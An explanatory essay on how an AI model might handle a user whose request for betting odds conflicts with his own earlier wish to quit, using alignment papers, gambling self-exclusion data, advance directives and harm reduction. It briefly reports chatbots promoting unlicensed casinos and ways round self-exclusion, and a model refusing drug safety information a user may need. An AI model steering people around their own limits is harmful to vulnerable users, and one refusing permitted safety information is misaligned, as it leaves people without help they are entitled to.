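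OpenAI's 2026 guidance on context addresses this kind of failure, but publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025), which audits models against their own developers' published rules, found significant gaps, and compliance differed by up to 20% between developers. OpenAI reports from its own tests that GPT-5 and later models follow the Spec more consistently than earlier ones. According to Newsroom America, it also admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

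## How an assistant should respond when a request conflicts with a person's own goals

Developers' published rules leave a lot to a model's judgement, so a worked example is useful. On Monday, Tom tells his assistant that he has quit gambling and asks it not to help him bet. On Friday night, he asks it for the odds on a football match. He is an adult, betting is legal where he lives, and the money is his own.

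### Six things the assistant could follow

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. They lead to different answers for Tom.

| The assistant follows | Meaning | On Friday night |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Tom tells it to do | His two instructions conflict |
| Intentions | What he means by them | He wants the odds, but Monday's request was meant for nights like this |
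| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Give the odds, if he usually bets on Fridays |
| Ideal preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Probably don't help him bet |
| Interests | What is objectively good for him | Probably don't help him bet |
| Values | What the assistant morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | Depends on how they weigh freedom against protection |

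Gabriel objects to revealed preferences partly because people sometimes prefer what harms them, for example when they are addicted or want to hurt themselves. People also have preferences about how others should live, and those who have had few opportunities may learn to want too little. Ideal preferences, such as Harsanyi's informed preferences, can still include a wish to harm oneself.

An assistant that served Tom's interests would not help him harm himself. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about which goals are rational, and he treats avoiding damage to people's interests as a rough boundary for acceptable AI. But Gabriel's examples of what is good for people include autonomy as well as health and security. It would be bad for Tom to lose £200 on a match, but also to let software decide how he spends his Friday nights.

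Gabriel favours principles that let users direct a system within limits. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. This would leave Tom free to bet. If his betting is to be limited, Tom is the obvious person to set the limit, and he tried to on Monday.

### What a good assistant would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor target for a general assistant because they change over time and differ between situations. It proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected should agree on. A bookmaker's chatbot, a general assistant and an app for people in recovery could then give Tom different answers and each be right to do so.

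According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant admits it is uncertain about what a person wants and doesn't pretend to know which of two hard-to-compare options is better. It also recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. These standards favour different responses on Friday night. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it is hard to decide how much weight to give a person's past, present and future selves, or which changes of mind are legitimate.

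One way to judge a change of mind is to look at the reasons for it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a preference ordering records values, impulses and addictions in the same way. They want AI systems to represent why people value things, so that they can distinguish a change people would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or drift. If Tom said he had cleared his debts and agreed a £10 limit with his wife, he would be answering the concerns he had on Monday, which "I feel lucky" does not do. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

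### Five possible responses

The assistant could simply comply. This respects Tom's latest decision, but it makes Monday's request pointless, because that request could only matter when he asked for help with a bet.

If the assistant refuses, it keeps to Monday's request, but Tom can find the odds elsewhere in seconds. He may also learn not to tell it about his goals. How the assistant refuses matters too. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) introduces the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the damage that a sudden refusal might do. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes instructions, based on how people help others in distress, that improved models' refusals by 28% on psychological criteria. That figure doesn't measure what users did next.

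The assistant could ask Tom whether he still wants the odds, but his answer may do little to distinguish a considered change of mind from a lapse. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that 95% of people who had reconsidered would say yes, as would 80% of people having a lapse. With these invented numbers, a yes raises the chance of a considered change only from 50% to 54%. Asking what has changed since Monday would be more useful.

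The assistant could also remind Tom once of what he said, then give him the odds if he still wants them. If Bernheim and Rangel are right that cravings stop people thinking about consequences, a reminder could help by bringing his reasons from Monday back to mind. The assistant should plainly repeat what he said, without lecturing him or appealing to guilt.

Finally, the assistant could enforce a limit, but only if Tom asked on Monday for something firmer, such as a refusal that lasts six months or a limit that takes three days to lift.

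### When a reminder is the best choice

A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what the choice between complying, refusing and reminding depends on. Let p be the chance that Friday's request is a considered change of mind, so that 1 − p is the chance of a lapse. Helping with a lapse costs 4, and so does refusing someone who has really reconsidered. A reminder costs 0.3 in annoyance and prevents half of lapses, after which the assistant complies. The expected costs are

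comply: 4(1 − p)

refuse: 4p

remind, then defer: 0.3 + 0.5 × 4(1 − p) = 2.3 − 2p

| Chance of a considered change | Comply | Refuse | Remind, then defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

Reminding is the best of the three responses when p is between about 0.38 and 0.85. Refusing is better below that range, and complying is better above it. The range is wide, which helps because the assistant can only guess at p.

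The result depends heavily on whether reminders work. If they prevented only a tenth of lapses, reminding would not be the best choice for any value of p. Developers would therefore need to measure how often people decide not to go ahead after seeing a reminder, and whether those who go ahead regret it.

The assistant can refine its guess from what Tom says, whether he is trying to win back money he has just lost, and how he felt after earlier exceptions. If he has ignored the reminder on ten Fridays and regretted it by Saturday eight times, p is about 0.2 and refusing looks better. But the assistant should not start refusing without warning. It could raise the pattern with Tom on a Saturday and offer him a firmer limit, so that any later refusal is one he has agreed to.

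### Limits that gamblers already set

Many gamblers already use firm limits. Britain's Gamstop lets people exclude themselves from online gambling for six months to five years. Gamstop (2026) reports that 614,738 people were on the register in July 2026, more than half of them for the full five years. Australia's BetStop lets people exclude themselves from online and phone betting for three months to life. By the end of June 2026, 65,430 people had registered, according to *BetStop*, a statistics page published by the regulator, ACMA.

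People who exclude themselves from gambling generally report that it helps. An Ipsos evaluation found that 75% of Gamstop users had stopped gambling online and almost half had stopped gambling altogether (SBC News, *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape*, 2025). But people who register usually want to cut down, and some would have done so anyway. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level*, a review of earlier reviews, found the evidence too weak to say firmly whether self-exclusion works.

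People who exclude themselves from gambling often breach the exclusion. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year. Of the 135 who had used the national register, 49% had gambled while excluded, most often at online casinos. Every licensed operator has to check the register, so much of this gambling probably took place on foreign sites. *Self-exclusion from gambling* cites a survey of people with lifetime exclusions in which only 13% had gone about six years without a single bet, which is a strict test. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study in which symptoms of problem gambling fell within six months of exclusion, though less among the fifth of people who had tried to breach it.

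An assistant could make self-exclusion easier to breach by finding sites that don't check the register. Peigné and Portocarrero (2026), in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, tested seven chatbots in ten European countries and found that Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok promoted unlicensed casinos and ways round self-exclusion. This case is easier than Tom's because someone who asks how to get round their own exclusion has revealed that they set a limit, so an assistant can decline without knowing anything else about them.

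A limit should also be neither too easy nor too hard to cancel. In the *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop*, Eccles (2025) heard that people could sometimes cancel a self-exclusion too easily, but warned that a harder process might deter them from registering. Australian law bars first-time registrants from cancelling in the first three months. Eccles recommended extending this rule to people who register again, because repeatedly registering and cancelling can be a sign of harm.

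British banks use a delay instead. Customers can switch off a block on gambling payments whenever they like, but most banks wait 48 or 72 hours before allowing the payments again. Suppose Tom had asked his assistant for a similar delay. If it prevents 80% of lapses and costs him 1 when he has really reconsidered, because he misses the match, its expected cost is

p + 0.2 × 4(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.2p

With these numbers, a delay that Tom chose in advance is better than complying, refusing or reminding whenever p is between about 0.21 and 0.68, which includes many of the most uncertain cases. The delay also leaves the final decision to him.

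BetStop also lets users name someone to receive a message when, for example, an exclusion is about to end. Only about one user in ten does so, but Eccles reports that 70% of those users choose a lifetime exclusion, compared with 56% of the rest. The difference may only mean that people with more resolve are more willing to tell a friend. An assistant could still offer the option on Monday, when it asks Tom what he wants it to do if he changes his mind.

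### Directives written for a crisis

Psychiatry has a related precedent in the advance directive, in which a person who is well writes down how they want doctors to treat them if they later become too ill to decide. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) describe a trial in France with 394 people who had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder and had been hospitalised against their will in the previous year. Peer workers, who had experienced mental illness themselves, offered to help a randomly chosen group write a directive.

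Over the next 12 months, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group. Overall admission rates were closer, at 35.7% and 39.9%, so part of the difference came from people going in voluntarily. Only 29 people in the first group used their directive in a crisis, and support from a peer worker may explain some of the effect. Tinland and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of five trials in which advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25%. However, *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* reports only a weak link between shared decision-making in general and fewer compulsory admissions.

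Some directives go further and bind the person who writes them. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that people use these to consent in advance to treatment they may refuse when ill, and that they cannot withdraw this consent in the circumstances the directive covers. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

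A directive of this kind would be a poor model for Tom because it relies on someone judging that illness has impaired the person's ability to decide. Tom can probably still weigh up a bet on Friday night, and a chatbot is badly placed to judge whether he can. Gambling registers avoid this problem because the exclusion runs for a fixed term whatever state the person is in. Directives would be a closer model for someone with bipolar disorder who, while well, asked their assistant not to help them spend their savings during a manic episode.

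### Why Monday should bind Friday

An assistant needs a reason to give a person's earlier decision more weight than a later one. People leave jobs and religions that they once meant to keep for life, and an assistant that held them to their old plans would be intolerable.

Monday's request carries weight partly because Tom was thinking about Friday when he made it. He expected to want to bet and asked the assistant not to help when he did. His request on Friday may ignore his reasons for quitting. If he addresses those reasons, as he does when he mentions his debts and the £10 limit, Monday's request loses much of its force.

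Also, Tom has probably learned nothing new, unlike the woman who asks for pain relief once she is in labour. He had already been through many Friday nights when he decided to quit, so he knew what they were like.

Many people who have experienced severe changes in judgement want their calmer decisions to prevail. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder, about a third of whom had been detained in hospital. Of all respondents, 82% supported the idea of self-binding directives, and most of these supporters said illness distorted their thinking. The 12% who rejected the idea included 26 people who considered their thinking valid when unwell.

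This is weaker support than it seems, because only about 6% of the people invited completed the survey, and they were probably fairly well when they did. Their answers may therefore be another example of people, when calm, favouring the decisions they make when calm. Because a minority disagreed, an assistant also shouldn't assume that everyone wants to be bound. It should hold Tom to Monday's decision only as firmly as he asked it to, and only for a limited time.

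### Is this paternalism?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. An opponent could say that Tom is an adult asking for public information about a legal activity, that the assistant would give it to anyone else, and that he shouldn't get worse service because he was honest on Monday.

Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, thought it acceptable to pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because the person did not want to fall into the river. If the bridge was only risky, he thought others should warn the person and let them decide. He made an exception for children and for people too delirious, excited or absorbed to reflect properly. The dispute about Tom is partly about whether craving also prevents proper reflection. Many addicted people respond to prices and other incentives, so craving probably does not remove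 the ability to reflect altogether. That favours a warning, such as a reminder, over force.

Enforcing a limit interferes more, but Tom requested it. Germany's gambling register relies mainly on people's own requests to be excluded. Relatives and gambling companies can also request an exclusion, but *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* (Meyer, 2025) reports that players made 96.8% of the 303,876 requests in 2024. The other 3.2%, made by third parties, are clearer cases of paternalism.

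On Friday, Tom experiences the limit as interference, whoever set it, which is a reason to keep limits narrow. The assistant should decline to help with bets, but it has no reason to stop Tom reading about football or to report him to his wife. Refusal also becomes more serious as assistants handle more of everyday life, because if Tom could place bets only through his assistant, its refusal would amount to a ban.

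### Misjudging or exposing the user

The assistant may misunderstand the situation. Tom might want the odds for a statistics class, or his brother might be using the account. By "gambling" Tom may have meant only casinos. A reminder does little harm in these cases because he can explain, whereas by refusing immediately the assistant would treat its guess as fact.

The assistant would make more mistakes if it tried to diagnose people who had told it nothing. Suppose that 2% of people who ask for odds have a gambling problem, and that a system correctly classifies 90% of them and 90% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag 18 who have a problem and 98 who do not, so about 84% of its flags would be wrong. Relying on what people have said about their own goals is much safer.

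But the assistant has to store sensitive information to remember those goals, and a record of Tom's gambling problem would be valuable to a betting company. BetStop partly solves this problem by having companies send customers' details to the register to check for a match. Some companies would prefer to be notified each time someone registers, but Eccles rejected this because nobody could protect such data across nearly 200 companies. An assistant could similarly store only the limit and its end date, and let Tom see and delete the record. If other apps need to know about the limit, the assistant could tell them it exists without explaining why. It should also avoid mentioning gambling when someone else may be listening or looking at the screen.

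### The willing user

Some people who gamble don't want to stop. If Tom had never mentioned quitting, his request would not conflict with any stated goal, and the assistant should normally answer it. The same applies if he thinks it over for a month and decides that he enjoys a small bet, because that decision would be better evidence of what he wants than an old note in the assistant's memory.

An assistant could reasonably tell Bob, the long-term smoker, where to buy cigarettes if he asked, but it should not offer them unprompted. Eccles similarly recommends that betting companies send no marketing to anyone who has ever been on BetStop, even after their exclusion ends, unless the person asks for it unprompted. An assistant could follow the same rule by never suggesting a bet to someone who has told it about a gambling problem.

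### When people will do it anyway

Refusing a request can be dangerous when it leaves someone without safety information. Harm reduction means trying to limit the damage from risky behaviour without requiring people to stop. Examples include giving clean needles to people who inject drugs and warning them not to mix opioids with alcohol or sedatives.

Suppose 100 people who use opioids ask whether it is safe to take a sedative as well, and 90 of them will take both tonight if they get no answer. If each of the 90 has a 2% risk of an overdose, the expected number of overdoses is 1.8. Now suppose a clear warning halves the risk for those who still take both. Even if the answer encouraged all 100 to do so, the expected number would fall to 1. In this invented example, withholding the answer could be safer only if fewer than 50 of them would take both without an answer.

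Harm reduction also avoids part of the conflict between what a person wants when calm and what they want when craving. Their preference about injecting heroin may change between the two states, but in both they prefer a clean needle to a used one.

A model that refuses whenever drugs are mentioned can withhold information a person needs to stay safe. In an example from *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), a model taking account of a user's drug addiction declined to compare the effects of cocaine and methamphetamine, because the comparison might encourage use or help the person choose between them. This worry is reasonable if the person wants a recommendation. But if they have already taken one of the drugs, they may urgently need to know which symptoms are dangerous.

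The equivalent for Tom is help limiting his losses. If he insists on betting after a reminder, the assistant could suggest a fixed stake, a deposit limit and a time to stop. It could also mention a gambling helpline, without requiring him to call it before giving him the odds. But the assistant should not help him evade a limit he set. If he had asked for a three-day delay, it could discuss his losses and the urge to bet but still decline to give him the odds.

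The argument does not extend to instructions for self-harm. An assistant can explain how to care for an existing injury and when to get medical help, but a method of causing an injury is not safety information. If someone says they will hurt themselves no matter how the assistant answers, the assistant should treat this as a sign of danger, not as a reason to supply a method.

### When a life is in danger

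The calculation for Tom weights both kinds of error equally, which makes sense when the worst likely result is a lost bet. If someone in a suicidal crisis asks for a means of killing themselves, helping could cause their death, while a mistaken refusal leaves them free to think again. Suppose that helping in a crisis has a weight of 400 instead of 4, with the other numbers unchanged. Reminding the person of their earlier goals and then complying would be better than refusing only if the assistant were more than 98% sure that the request was considered. It could never be that sure from a conversation, so it should refuse, even if one thinks that helping with a settled wish to die could be right.

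The assistant should refuse to provide the means of suicide, even if the person has never stated a goal of staying alive. Suicidal intent often passes within hours, so helping someone get through the night may be enough to prevent a death. The assistant should say plainly what it won't help with and keep talking. It should ask whether they are in immediate danger, and encourage them to move away from anything they might use and to contact someone they trust, a crisis line or the emergency services. It should suggest these contacts even if the person earlier asked it not to mention professional help.

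When someone has overdosed, an assistant has to advise calling an ambulance before considering whether the person meant to take the drug or had promised to stop.

Danger to life also reduces the privacy a person can expect, but only to a point. An assistant can offer a crisis line on weak evidence, because a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the person's time. Alerting other people without permission requires much stronger evidence, since it could send police to someone who was writing a novel, or lead a person in real distress to keep quiet next time. It would be better to ask people while they are well whom they would want the assistant to contact, as with the support person on BetStop.
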